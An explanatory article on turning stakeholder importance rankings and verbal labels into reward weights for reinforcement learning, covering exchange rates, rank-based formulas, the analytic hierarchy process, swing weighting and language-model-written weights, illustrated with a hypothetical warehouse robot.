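# Turning stakeholder importance rankings into reward weights for reinforcement learning

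## What an importance ranking says and what a reward weight does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Someone has to write the rule that assigns the reward, and for most practical tasks it has to cover several concerns. For self-driving cars, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress to the destination, time on the road, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and various effects on everyone outside the car. Stakeholders such as passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians often state their priorities in words or ranks, for example, that safety is of extreme importance and speed of high importance. To build a reward from such a statement, a designer usually picks a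 numerical weight for each concern. The statement then affects the trained system's behaviour only through those weights.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, which for a warehouse robot might include its position, load and battery charge, and the people and shelves nearby. The learner, called the agent, takes an action, such as turning, speeding up or stopping. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a single number for that step. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. In a small problem it can be a lookup table, and in a large one it is typically a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. Training changes the policy so that the reward goes up.

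What training tries to raise is the total over time and not the reward of any one step. This total is the return:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps after the first counts for about 0.37. At γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Knox and colleagues treat this as the right choice for tasks with a definite end, such as a single drive, but nearly all the driving papers they studied discount anyway because it helps training.

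The same policy can earn different returns by chance, so its value is its expected return. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. A reward function therefore ranks every possible policy from best to worst. If stakeholders would have ranked the policies differently, better training won't fix the mismatch, because even a perfect optimiser would only find a policy that the reward function ranks highest.

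### The weighted sum

An objective is one thing the stakeholders care about, measured by a number. With several objectives, each step yields several numbers, and a policy has a list of values (V₁, …, Vₙ) instead of a single value. Lists are harder to compare because one policy may have fewer collisions than another but also make fewer deliveries, and the lists alone are not enough to determine which policy is better.

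A few comparisons between policies need no priorities. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), which trains driving policies for trucks to trade off safety, time and energy, uses the standard definition, in which one policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is non-dominated if no other available policy dominates it. Discarding dominated policies is safe whatever the stakeholders' priorities, as long as more of each objective is always better. Several non-dominated policies usually remain, and choosing among them requires information about which objectives matter more.

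A function that turns the list into a single number supplies that information. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, call it a scalarisation function, and they describe situations in which converting the problem in advance is impossible, infeasible or undesirable. Designers very often do it anyway, and the form they reach for is the weighted sum:

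$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Here r₁ to rₙ are the objectives' measurements at one step, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective contributes to the total. This definition refers to a unit, whereas the phrase "extreme importance" does not.

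Driving research has a version of this formula with four terms, for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the papers they reviewed leave out the weights and just add the terms. This still sets every weight to 1, so one unit of comfort offsets one unit of safety, in whatever units the designers happened to pick.

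### Why only ratios matter

The expected return of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the expected returns, so a policy's overall value is

$$V = w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2 + \dots + w_n V_n$$

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number, say 2, doubles the overall value of every policy and leaves the order of the policies unchanged. *SUN* (2026), a work on robot learning, includes this rule in a prompt for a supervising program, stating that weights of 1 and 2 express the same relative preference as weights of 2 and 4. The overall size of the reward can still affect how well a particular algorithm trains, but not which policy is optimal. Hayes and colleagues can therefore require the weights to add up to 1 without ruling out any relative preferences. For the same reason, a single weight has no meaning by itself. Abouelazm and colleagues make a similar complaint about driving rewards,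 where a collision penalty set by hand is hard to interpret because its effect depends heavily on the size of the other terms.

What does have a meaning is the ratio of two weights. Suppose policy B gives up one unit of objective 1 compared with policy A, and gains x units of objective 2. The sum rates the two policies equally when

$$w_1 \times 1 = w_2 \times x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{w_1}{w_2}$$

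The ratio w₁/w₂ is an exchange rate, the amount of objective 2 that makes up for losing one unit of objective 1. Decision analysts had this idea long before it was applied to robots, and Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls it a value trade-off. With n objectives, there are n − 1 independent rates, and the others can be calculated from these by division.

Sometimes the exchange rate is literally a price. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) introduces Minecart, a test problem in which a cart digs up ores, sells them at a base and burns fuel on the way. The weights are the current prices. When the prices change, the best way to run the cart may change too, even though the mines and the cart stay the same.

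Reward weights set the rate at which gains on one objective make up for losses on another, but how much of each objective the agent achieves also depends on which policies exist. A weight of 70% on safety therefore doesn't mean that behaviour will be 70% safe. Hayes and colleagues warn against a closely related mistake. An operator who wants to double a power system's average output can't count on getting there by doubling the reward for power, because the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear.

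### Order, strength and price

An importance ranking gives only an order. The ranking "safety, then speed, then energy" is compatible with weights of 3, 2 and 1, with weights of 1,000, 2 and 1, and with infinitely many others.

In *I2C-GRPO* (2026), the same expert ranking can produce very different reward weights. The paper covers the triage of alerts about denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic, and it rewards the system for capturing insights that experts have ranked by importance. For a list of ten, the formula gives the top insight 10 points, the next 9, and so on down to 1, then raises each score to an exponent that the ranking doesn't determine. With an exponent of 0, the top three insights carry 30% of the total weight, and the first insight weighs the same as the last. With an exponent of 1, the top three carry 49%, and the first weighs 10 times as much as the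 last. With an exponent of 2, those figures rise to 64% and 100 times.

Importance labels, such as "extreme", "high" and "moderate", add a rough indication of strength to the order. Two goals can share a label, which a strict ranking doesn't allow, and a drop from "extreme" to "moderate" suggests a wider gap than one from "extreme" to "high". The labels don't specify how much wider. Two managers who both label safety "extreme" may be willing to sacrifice very different amounts of other goals for it.

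An exchange rate, by contrast, states how much of one thing is worth one unit of another. Governments use one called the value of a statistical life, which puts a sum of money on a reduction in small risks of death. Knox and colleagues cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure, $11.6 million, as a possible ingredient for a driving reward in which every term is in dollars and needs no further weight. This figure can't be derived from the statement that safety comes first. An analyst can use it to compare the cost of a safer junction with the deaths it would prevent. Some people object to putting any price on life, but the figure can be checked, disputed and revised.

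### A warehouse robot

A hypothetical robot carries goods around a warehouse. Its stakeholders say that safety is of extreme importance, speed of high importance and energy use of moderate importance. The designers measure safety by collisions per shift and speed by deliveries per shift, and they have five policies to choose from. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Policy | Expected collisions per shift | Expected deliveries per shift |
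|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.001 | 60 |
| Steady | 0.005 | 70 |
| Brisk | 0.01 | 90 |
| Fast | 0.1 | 100 |

The robot hits something about once in a thousand shifts under Cautious and about once in ten under Fast. All five policies are non-dominated, because each one makes more deliveries than the one above it in the table but also has more collisions. A sixth policy with 0.01 collisions and 80 deliveries would be dominated, because Brisk makes ten more deliveries at the same collision rate.

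The table leaves out energy so that a single exchange rate is enough. Call it K, the number of deliveries that the reward gives up to avoid one collision. In terms of weights, K is the weight on collisions avoided divided by the weight on deliveries. Each policy then has the score

$$\text{score} = \text{deliveries} - K \times \text{collisions}$$

Adding energy back in would require a second rate, such as deliveries per kilowatt-hour, and the two rates together would determine how many kilowatt-hours a collision is worth.

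Suppose a designer hears "extreme importance" and sets K to 100, so that one collision cancels a hundred deliveries, a whole shift's work at top speed. The policies, from Parked to Fast, then score 0, 59.9, 69.5, 89 and 90. Fast wins, and the warehouse has a collision every ten shifts. Another designer hears the same words and sets K to 10,000. The scores become 0, 50, 20, −10 and −900, and Cautious wins. A third sets K to 100,000. Every policy that moves the robot now scores below zero, so Parked wins and the robot never leaves its dock.

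All three designers can fairly claim to have put safety above speed. "Safety matters more than speed" does not say how many deliveries one collision is worth, and in this warehouse that number decides whether the robot races, creeps or stands still. (A stakeholder might also mean that no number of deliveries is ever worth a collision, which is a strict priority and a different kind of instruction.)

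Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 makes the difference harder to see. Safety then has 99% of the total weight when K is 100 and 99.99% when K is 10,000. A manager comparing the two figures would probably put the difference down to rounding and expect the same policy from both, but the first leads to Fast and the second to Cautious, with a hundredfold difference in collisions.

### Who picks the number

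In practice, whoever writes the code tends to choose the weights. Knox and colleagues corresponded with researchers about how they had designed their driving rewards, and received descriptions of the process behind eight papers. In all eight cases, the researchers had written down a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or the terms by hand until the trained car drove acceptably. Hayes and colleagues describe an engineer doing the same for a water reservoir. The engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a reward for electricity and a smaller penalty for unmet irrigation, trains a policy, looks at it and tries again. ("Smaller" is a guess at what such an engineer would do, and that guess is itself an exchange rate.) They object that the engineer has to judge both what the government or the farmers want, which isn't an engineering question, and how the policy will respond to a change in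 the reward.

Adjusting reward weights after watching the system can be useful, because people often find out what they want by seeing a system do something else. Knox and colleagues accept a revision when the observed behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of what counts as a good outcome, but they object to changing the reward merely because a particular algorithm then learns better. An adjusted weight looks the same in either case, so stakeholders can't tell why it was changed unless someone records the reason.

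Keeping that record is important in medicine. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) points out that the weights in a combined reward embed judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs. If small changes to a reward produce qualitatively different policies, Zhao argues, the study has found a problem in its specification rather than the best policy. For systems that translate goals from ordinary language into rewards, Zhao asks for a record linking the stakeholder's statement to the reward term and the resulting behaviour.

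The path from an importance label to behaviour has six steps. Stakeholders give a label, and someone replaces it with a number. The number applies to a unit, such as one collision or one delivery. The designer adds the weighted terms into a single reward, an algorithm trains a policy on it, and the policy produces behaviour in the warehouse. The trade-off the stakeholders had in mind can change at any step, including the later ones, where nobody changes the weights.

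## From words and ranks to numbers

The warehouse stakeholders ranked safety first, speed second and energy third, and labelled them "extreme", "high" and "moderate". Decision analysts have several methods for turning such statements into weights. Some use only the order, while in others people compare the objectives two at a time and the analyst turns their answers into ratios. A designer can apply any of them by hand. Depending on the method, the weight on safety for this robot is 1.5 to 9 times the weight on speed.

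### Weights from a ranking alone

Danielson and Ekenberg (2017), in *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions*, compare formulas that need nothing but a ranking. With N objectives, where i = 1 is the most important, three common ones are

$$\text{rank-sum:}\quad w_i = \frac{N+1-i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}(N+1-j)}$$

$$\text{rank-reciprocal:}\quad w_i = \frac{1/i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} 1/j}$$

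$$\text{rank-order-centroid:}\quad w_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=i}^{N}\frac{1}{j}$$

For three objectives ranked in the order safety, speed, energy, the rank-sum formula assigns 3, 2 and 1 points and divides each by the total of 6, which gives weights of 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167. The rank-reciprocal formula assigns 1, 1/2 and 1/3 points and divides each by their total, which gives 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182. The centroid formula gives safety a third of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 0.611; speed a third of (1/2 + 1/3), or 0.278; and energy a third of 1/3, or 0.111.

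Each formula adds an assumption that the stakeholders never stated. The centroid formula treats all weights that respect the ranking as equally likely and takes their average. If safety ranks first and speed second among three objectives, the permitted weights form a triangle. At one corner safety has all the weight, at another safety and speed have half each, and at the last all three objectives have a third each. The centroid weights are the average of these corners.

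Rank-sum weights fit a different model, in which the stakeholder scores each objective separately from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the scores are then divided by their total. Before that division, the highest of three scores averages 75, the middle one 50 and the lowest 25, a ratio of 3 to 2 to 1. Rank-reciprocal weights have no comparable model behind them and assume that the second objective matters half as much as the first, and the third one-third as much.

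The adjustable formula that *I2C-GRPO* applied to security alerts generalises rank-sum weights, which it produces when its exponent is 1. Danielson and Ekenberg consider the exponent hard to estimate, and think this may make the formula less suitable for real decisions.

They tested the formulas on two million simulated decisions. In each one, a computer drew "true" weights and random scores for the options, gave each formula only the order of the weights, and checked whether the formula picked the best option under the true weights. With three objectives and three options, centroid weights were right 90.2% of the time and rank-reciprocal weights 89.5% when the computer drew the true weights evenly from all permitted combinations. When it instead drew them by scoring each objective independently, the figures were 87.3% and 88.3%. Equal weights, which ignore the ranking, were right only 72.9%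 of the time under the first method and 78.3% under the second. Using the ranking therefore improves decisions substantially, but with so few objectives the choice of formula makes little difference.

With twelve objectives and twelve options, changing how the true weights are drawn lowers the centroid formula's hit rate from 83.4% to 73.4% and the rank-reciprocal formula's from 76.8% to 63.1%. Danielson and Ekenberg concede that nobody can know which of the two ways of drawing them is closer to how real people think. With three objectives, raising the number of options from three to fifteen lowers the centroid formula's best hit rate from 90.2% to 79.1%, and a learning algorithm chooses among far more than fifteen policies. Hit rates also don't measure how bad the misses are, which is the main worry when one of the objectives is safety.

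### Weights from pairwise comparisons

The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, uses more information than a ranking. People compare the objectives in pairs and describe each difference in words, and the analyst replaces the words with numbers from 1 to 9. *Subjective weights*, the documentation of the decision-making package pymcdm, lists the standard wording: 1 for equal importance, 3 for moderate, 5 for strong, 7 for very strong and 9 for "extreme importance". Even numbers cover the cases in between. If safety scores 5 against speed, speed scores 1/5 against safety.

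"Extreme importance" on this scale describes a comparison between two objectives. The warehouse stakeholders applied the phrase to safety alone, so their labels can't be used directly in the process. Someone has to either ask them how safety compares with speed or guess the answer.

Suppose the designers settle on "strong" for safety over speed, "moderate" for speed over energy and "extreme" for safety over energy. With rows and columns in the order safety, speed, energy, the comparison matrix is

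$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 & 9 \\ 1/5 & 1 & 3 \\ 1/9 & 1/3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

*COHERE* (2025), which applies the process to the choice between radio networks, uses a simple way to get weights from such a matrix: divide each entry by the total of its column, then average along each row. The columns here add up to 1.311, 6.333 and 13, so the safety row becomes 0.763, 0.789 and 0.692, with an average of 0.748. Speed comes out at 0.180 and energy at 0.071. Saaty's own method takes the principal eigenvector, the list of weights w that satisfies

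$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w$$

where λ_max is the largest number for which such a list exists. It gives 0.751, 0.178 and 0.070. By either method, safety weighs a little over four times as much as speed.

The three comparisons don't quite agree with one another. If safety is 5 times as important as speed, and speed 3 times as important as energy, then safety should be 15 times as important as energy, but the scale stops at 9. Saaty measured such disagreement with the consistency index:

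$$CI = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - n}{n - 1}$$

The consistency index is zero when all the comparisons agree with one another. In this example λ_max is 3.029 and the index is 0.015. The consistency ratio divides the index by its average over random matrices of the same size. In *Rethinking Weight Elicitation for Analytic Hierarchies*, Hayashi (1999) averaged the index over all 4,913 possible three-by-three matrices on the scale and got 0.5245, which makes the ratio here 0.03, below the usual limit of 0.1.

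That limit is lenient. With three objectives, a direct comparison can differ by a factor of about 2.6 from the value implied by the other two and still pass. A low ratio shows only that the answers agree with each other. For example, *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) uses a program to fill in the matrix from statistical distances between sets of data instead of asking experts, so the matrix is consistent by design even though no person made the comparisons.

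The consistency check can lead a designer to weaken a strong priority. A designer who hears "extreme importance" may enter 9 for safety over speed. With speed still at 3 over energy, consistency requires 27 for safety over energy, but the scale stops at 9. Entering 9 there raises the consistency ratio to 0.13, which fails the check, and the derived weights put safety at only 6.2 times speed. An easy way to pass is to lower the score for safety over speed. If the designer leaves energy out, only one comparison remains, so no inconsistency is possible and safety's weight is exactly 9 times speed's.

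| Method | Safety | Speed | Energy | Safety ÷ speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-sum | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 1.5 |
| Rank-reciprocal | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 2.0 |
| Rank-order-centroid | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 | 2.2 |
| Pairwise, "moderate" between neighbouring labels | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.077 | 3.0 |
| Pairwise, the matrix above | 0.751 | 0.178 | 0.070 | 4.2 |
| Pairwise, "extreme" for safety over speed, no energy | 0.900 | 0.100 | – | 9.0 |

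Every row is consistent with the stakeholders' ranking, but the ratios don't have units yet. If the designers applied them to raw collisions and deliveries, even at a ratio of 9 one collision would count only as much as nine deliveries, and Fast would easily score highest. Suppose they instead rescale collisions and deliveries so that each runs from 0 for the worst of the five policies to 1 for the best. The switch from Brisk to Cautious then comes at a ratio of about 3.3, again leaving energy aside. Brisk scores highest in the first four rows, even though it has ten times as many collisions as Cautious, which scores highest in the last two.

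### What people mean by "strong"

The numbers Saaty assigns to words are a convention. Hayashi compares three scales, in which "strong" stands for 5 on Saaty's, 2.33 on the balanced scale and 1.72 on the third, while "extreme" stands for 9, 9 and 13.93. The balanced scale was a response to the uneven steps in Saaty's. With two objectives, moving from 1 to 2 on Saaty's scale raises the more important one's weight from 50% to 67%, but moving from 8 to 9 raises it only from 89% to 90%. On the balanced scale, each step adds five percentage points to that weight.

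For the robot, the same three verbal judgements, "strong", "moderate" and "extreme", give safety 4.2 times the weight of speed on Saaty's scale and 3.2 times on the balanced one. With the rescaled objectives, moving from Saaty's scale to the balanced one switches the winner from Cautious to Brisk.

The dissertation *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) reports that people used slightly stronger words on the balanced scale than on Saaty's, but not nearly enough to make up for the lower ratios it assigns to those words. This suggests that they didn't choose their words with the numbers in mind. "Very strongly more important" rose from 13% of answers on Saaty's scale to 19% on the balanced one, while "strongly more important" fell from 22% to 18% and "extremely more important" went from 6% to 7%. As a result, 52% of answers on Saaty's scale stood for a ratio of 5 or more,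 compared with only 12% on the balanced scale.

So people used the words in much the same way regardless of the numbers assigned to them, and the choice of scale strongly affected the weights. Pöyhönen also found that the meaning of a word varied between people, and from one decision to another depending on the other items being compared.

Asking for numbers directly doesn't avoid the problem. In an online experiment, Pöyhönen and a colleague compared five weighting methods: the analytic hierarchy process, direct weighting, trade-off questions, SMART and SWING. In theory all five should produce the same weights, but the weights differed. Pöyhönen attributes this to people starting from whatever number the method suggests and moving away from it in roughly even steps. SMART gives the least important objective 10 points and asks people to score the others against it, while SWING starts by giving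 the most important objective 100 points.

In Pöyhönen's example, someone scores four objectives 10, 20, 40 and 70 under SMART but might score the same four 70, 80, 90 and 100 under SWING. The order is the same, but the top objective's weight is seven times the bottom one's under SMART and about 1.4 times under SWING. Pöyhönen concludes that people often give numbers that reflect only the order, while the theory treats the gaps between the numbers as meaningful.

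Most participants in these experiments were students with no stake in the outcome, and Pöyhönen warns against assuming that real decisions would produce the same results. But the experiments resemble surveys, such as an importance questionnaire emailed to stakeholders, because people write down weights in both and nobody discusses the answers with them.

### Splitting an objective

Designers also decide how many objectives there are. Experiments from the late 1980s found that an objective tends to receive more total weight when the analyst splits it into parts. Pöyhönen objected that these studies relied on averages over large groups, which may match nobody's opinion, and helped run a new experiment that examined individuals' weights. Splitting an objective did change them, but the objective's total weight could go down as well as up.

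The rank-based formulas produce this effect even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose the warehouse designers split speed into deliveries per shift and average waiting time, and the stakeholders rank safety first, deliveries second, waiting time third and energy last. Before the split, safety weighed 1.5 times as much as speed. Rank-sum weights for four objectives are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so after the split the two speed measures together weigh 0.5 and safety weighs 0.4.

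If the designers instead split safety into collisions with people and collisions with shelves, and the stakeholders rank these first and second, safety weighs 0.7 in total and speed 0.2. The ratio of safety to speed can therefore be 0.8, 1.5 or 3.5, depending on how the designers divided the list. With centroid weights, the ratio is 2.2 before any split and 1.25 or 5.4 afterward.

This matters for reward design because engineers often add terms for reasons unrelated to priorities, such as having another sensor or finding that an extra signal speeds up training. The risk is greatest when two terms measure nearly the same thing, because one improvement is then rewarded twice. Setting the overall weights for safety and speed first, then dividing each weight among its parts, prevents the number of terms from changing the overall balance by itself. However, Pöyhönen notes that weighting level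 by level tends to produce steeper weights than weighting all the parts at once.

### Critics and defenders of the process

Hayashi collected six criticisms of the analytic hierarchy process from the literature. Two concern the scale: its words have no operational meaning, and its numbers force inconsistencies because the product of two of them can fall outside the scale. The comparisons are also burdensome, since n objectives require n(n − 1)/2 of them, or 45 for ten objectives. The axioms behind the process don't rest on testable descriptions of rational behaviour. The criticism that matters most for reward weights is that people are asked how important an objective is without being told which levels of it are at stake. The sixth criticism, rank reversal, caused a long dispute.

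Rank reversal arises because the full process also scores the options and scales the scores under each objective to add up to 1. Suppose safety has a weight of 55% and speed 45%. Cautious is three times as good as Brisk on safety, and Brisk is three times as good as Cautious on speed. Cautious then scores 0.75 on safety and 0.25 on speed, for a total of 0.525, and beats Brisk at 0.475. Adding an exact copy of Cautious makes Brisk the winner, even though neither original option has changed. Cautious and its copy each score 3/7 on safety and 1/5 on speed, for a total of 0.326, while Brisk totals 0.349.

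Critics see rank reversal as a defect. Saaty replied to one of them, the decision analyst James Dyer, in 1990. Defenders later presented rank reversal as an advantage, since people also change their rankings when new options appear. Hayashi answered that nobody had shown that the reversals produced by the process match the ones people make. The process can avoid the problem by rating each option against a fixed standard instead of against the other options.

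The dispute over rank reversal matters less for reward design, because designers usually borrow only the weights on the objectives, and a fixed reward function scores each policy independently of the others. Reversal can still occur if the scaling of an objective depends on which policies are being compared.

The defence of the verbal scale is more modest. Pöyhönen, whose results gave the critics much of their evidence, argues that the numbers aren't essential to any method, since an analyst can run the process with another scale or start SMART from a number other than 10. On this view no method is superior, and any is acceptable if a skilled analyst challenges inconsistent answers and lets people revise their weights. In a small preliminary experiment, people who had learned more about the methodology showed weaker biases.

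Hayashi accepts that new scales can fix the arithmetic but thinks they leave the question unclear, and prefers methods such as swing weighting that state the worst and best levels of each objective. For a designer who needs an exchange rate between objectives, Hayashi's argument is stronger. A better number for "strongly more important" won't help if the person answering was picturing a scratched shelf and the designer was picturing a broken leg.

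### From comparisons to rewards

Engineers have already used the process in reinforcement learning. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Multi-Criteria Decision Support System for Textile Manufacturing* (2020), it supplies the weights that combine several production goals into one. Others set the numbers from stated principles. *Visual navigation technology for autonomous driving robots based on strategic gradient-REINFORCE algorithm* calls arrival the core task and avoiding collisions the safety bottom line, then sets the reward for arriving at +100 and the penalty for a collision at −50. It reports that data from past navigation also informed the values. If a collision ends the trip and no other rewards or penalties apply, setting off has a higher expected reward than staying put unless the chance of a collision is above two in three, a
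 risk few people would consider compatible with a safety bottom line.

More recently, researchers have used language models to make the comparisons. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to weight the criteria by which another program scores answers. The model compares each pair of criteria twice, once in each order, and the pair counts as equal if the two results disagree. Otherwise, the criterion judged more important gets a fixed ratio α over the other. The weights are computed with Saaty's eigenvector method, and the model repeats its comparisons when the consistency ratio is too high.

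This avoids having to interpret "strong" or "extreme", but the strength of the priorities now depends on α, which the researchers choose. For three criteria in a strict order, the first weighs 2.1 times as much as the second when α is 3, and 4.3 times as much when α is 9. Yang and colleagues report that their weights beat equal weights and several rival methods on six sets of paired answers with known preferences, and led to better policies in later training. This is evidence that the model's judgments of importance are useful for judging answers, but the experiments didn't test whether the weights match what a particular group of stakeholders wants.

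*Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) has language models carry out the whole process and introduces a benchmark with expert annotations for checking the results. *CritLens* (2026) presents a tool for making decisions from written reviews that lets people correct a model's initial weights. The paper notes that people's preferences often differ from those weights once they have looked at the evidence. The tool then adjusts the corrected weights to fit the 1 to 9 scale and a consistency ratio of at most 0.1. Because the scale stops at 9, someone who wants one criterion to outweigh another by twenty to one can't enter that comparison.

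### Language models that write the weights

A designer can also describe the goal to a language model in ordinary words and ask it for reward weights, without making any comparisons. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a racing game. The goal was to finish laps as fast as possible without leaving the track, and the reward was a weighted sum of terms such as speed and a penalty for going off the road. OpenAI's o3 model proposed weights, the researchers trained a driver on them, and o3 then proposed new weights based on a written summary of the results. A human expert did the same job from the same kind of summary, and neither was shown any video. The researchers judged each set of weights on 250 test runs.

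Both sets of initial weights performed badly. The driver trained on the model's initial weights completed 12.4% of its runs and left the road in 83.2%, while the driver trained on the expert's completed none and ran out of time in 94%. The model's weights produced 73.6% success after one round of feedback and 80.4% after five. The expert's weights reached 93.6% after four rounds, but the expert then made another change that lowered the success rate to 26.0%.

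This comparison between human and machine is weak evidence because it used one game, one expert and a language model that newer ones have since overtaken. The poor start on both sides is more interesting, because both had the goal and a description of what each reward term measured, yet neither could work out from these which weights would achieve the goal. They found out by training a driver and looking at what it did.

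*ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also depends on feedback, using a language model to write the reward terms and adjust their weights from training logs. Even when a weight started out wrong by a factor of 500, the search needed only 5.2 rounds on average to meet the user's requirements in a simulated task. A bad first number may therefore not matter much when the user has stated clear requirements, but a label such as "extreme importance" gives the search nothing to check against.

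Two robotics studies show how far reward weights can drift from stated priorities. In *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025), a language model rewrites the reward after each evaluation. In the third round, it responded to the robots' performance by raising the weight on keeping formation and changing the weights on avoiding obstacles and reaching the destination. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) compared weights that a model wrote directly with weights calculated by a rule that the model selected. The rules did better in most tasks, and the directly written weights made training less stable in complex ones. Both studies measured how well the robots learned their tasks, so they can't show whether the final balance between objectives was what anyone had asked for.

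*From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) instead splits the work between a small language model and a search program. The system controls a mobile phone network, whose operators state what they want from each service. The language model turns each statement into a template that lists objectives and constraints. After extra training on this task, it got 98% of the templates entirely right, up from 11.3%. The search program then looks for weights that make the network meet the template, by trying settings and measuring the results. An engineer can check the template against the operator's statement, and the network's performance against the template. The drawback is that operators have to say what results they want, which is harder than saying that speed is of high importance.

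Designers can also infer weights from people's choices instead of stated priorities, but the numbers can still change when they are converted for use in the reward. *REMOR* (2025), which trains a language model to write peer reviews, estimated how much each aspect of a review contributed to human preferences. Some weights came out negative, so the researchers required them all to be positive, then applied min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest weight from each weight and divides the results by the range. Fitted weights of 2, 3 and 4 would become 0, 0.5 and 1, so an aspect with half the weight of the top one would end up with none. The researchers added a small constant to keep any aspect from dropping out entirely, but this doesn't restore the exchange rates between aspects that the human choices implied.

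## Ranges, units and time

A designer who treats the 1 to 9 scale as a list of grades might give safety a 9 for "extreme" and speed a 5 for "high", but these numbers lack units. The 9 could apply to one collision, to one collision per thousand shifts or to the whole gap between the safest robot and the least safe one. The same 9 and 5 select Fast, Brisk or Cautious, depending on which of these the designer uses.

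### The same weights in different units

On the simplest reading, each collision subtracts 9 points and each delivery adds 5. The exchange rate K is then 9/5 = 1.8 deliveries per collision, and Fast scores highest. Its collisions cancel less than a fifth of a delivery per shift, and the five policies rank in the same order as they would if the designers had left safety out.

A safety manager might instead count collisions per thousand shifts. The figures from Parked to Fast then become 0, 1, 5, 10 and 100. If the designers apply the weight of 9 to these figures, an extra collision in every shift subtracts 9,000 points, K rises to 1,800 and Brisk scores highest.

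Rescaling removes the units. The range of an objective is the distance between its worst and best levels among the options, and dividing each measurement by its range leaves a plain number. With R for range, the exchange rate becomes

$$K = \frac{w_{\text{safety}}}{w_{\text{speed}}} \times \frac{R_{\text{deliveries}}}{R_{\text{collisions}}}$$

Over the five policies, deliveries have a range of 100 and collisions a range of 0.1, so K is 1.8 × 1,000 = 1,800. (This matches the safety manager's result because collisions per thousand shifts also run from 0 to 100.)

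Now suppose management rules out Fast, and the designers rescale over the four remaining policies. The range of collisions shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, while the range of deliveries shrinks only from 100 to 90. So K rises to 1.8 × 9,000 = 16,200, and Cautious scores highest. The table gives each policy's score in deliveries.

| How the designers apply 9 and 5 | K | Parked | Cautious | Steady | Brisk | Fast |
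|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per collision and per delivery | 1.8 | 0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 90.0 | **99.8** |
| Rescaled over five policies | 1,800 | 0 | 58.2 | 61.0 | **72.0** | −80.0 |
| Rescaled without Fast | 16,200 | 0 | **43.8** | −11.0 | −72.0 | – |

Fast came last in the second row, and nobody had chosen it. Removing it still reduced the warehouse's deliveries by 30 per shift and cut collisions to a tenth, even though no stakeholder had changed their mind about how important either was.

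Adding a bad option has the opposite effect. Suppose we add a policy called Reckless, with 2 collisions and 100 deliveries per shift. Fast dominates it, so no sensible reward would select it. But it widens the range of collisions to 2, which lowers K to 90, and Fast then beats Brisk by 91 to 89.1. This could easily happen in practice, because a designer who estimates ranges from trial runs will probably include some by half-trained robots that collide often, and some training algorithms automatically rescale rewards using the data collected so far.

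### Swing weights

Once the designers rescale an objective, its weight represents the value of going from its worst level to its best. Eliminating one collision in ten shifts is a much bigger improvement than eliminating one in a hundred shifts. The designers should therefore have reduced the weight on safety when the range of collision rates shrank, but they left it at 9.

Decision analysts have warned for decades against judging an objective's importance without regard to its range, and *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) collects their warnings. One, which Keeney co-wrote in 1999, is that calling one objective more important than another makes no sense without considering how much the options differ on it. Keeney's 2002 paper catalogues twelve common mistakes in setting value trade-offs.

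The analysts' remedy is the swing weight, which a person sets by judging the value of moving an objective from its worst level to its best. For the robot, an analyst could proceed as follows:

1. State the ranges. Collisions run from 0.1 per shift (worst) to 0 (best), and deliveries from 0 to 100.
2. Describe a robot at the worst level of both, which hits something every ten shifts and delivers nothing.
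3. Ask the stakeholder which objective they would move to its best level if they could move only one. That improvement gets 100 points.
4. Ask how much the other improvement is worth on the same scale.
5. Divide each score by its range to get a weight per unit. The ratio of these weights is K.

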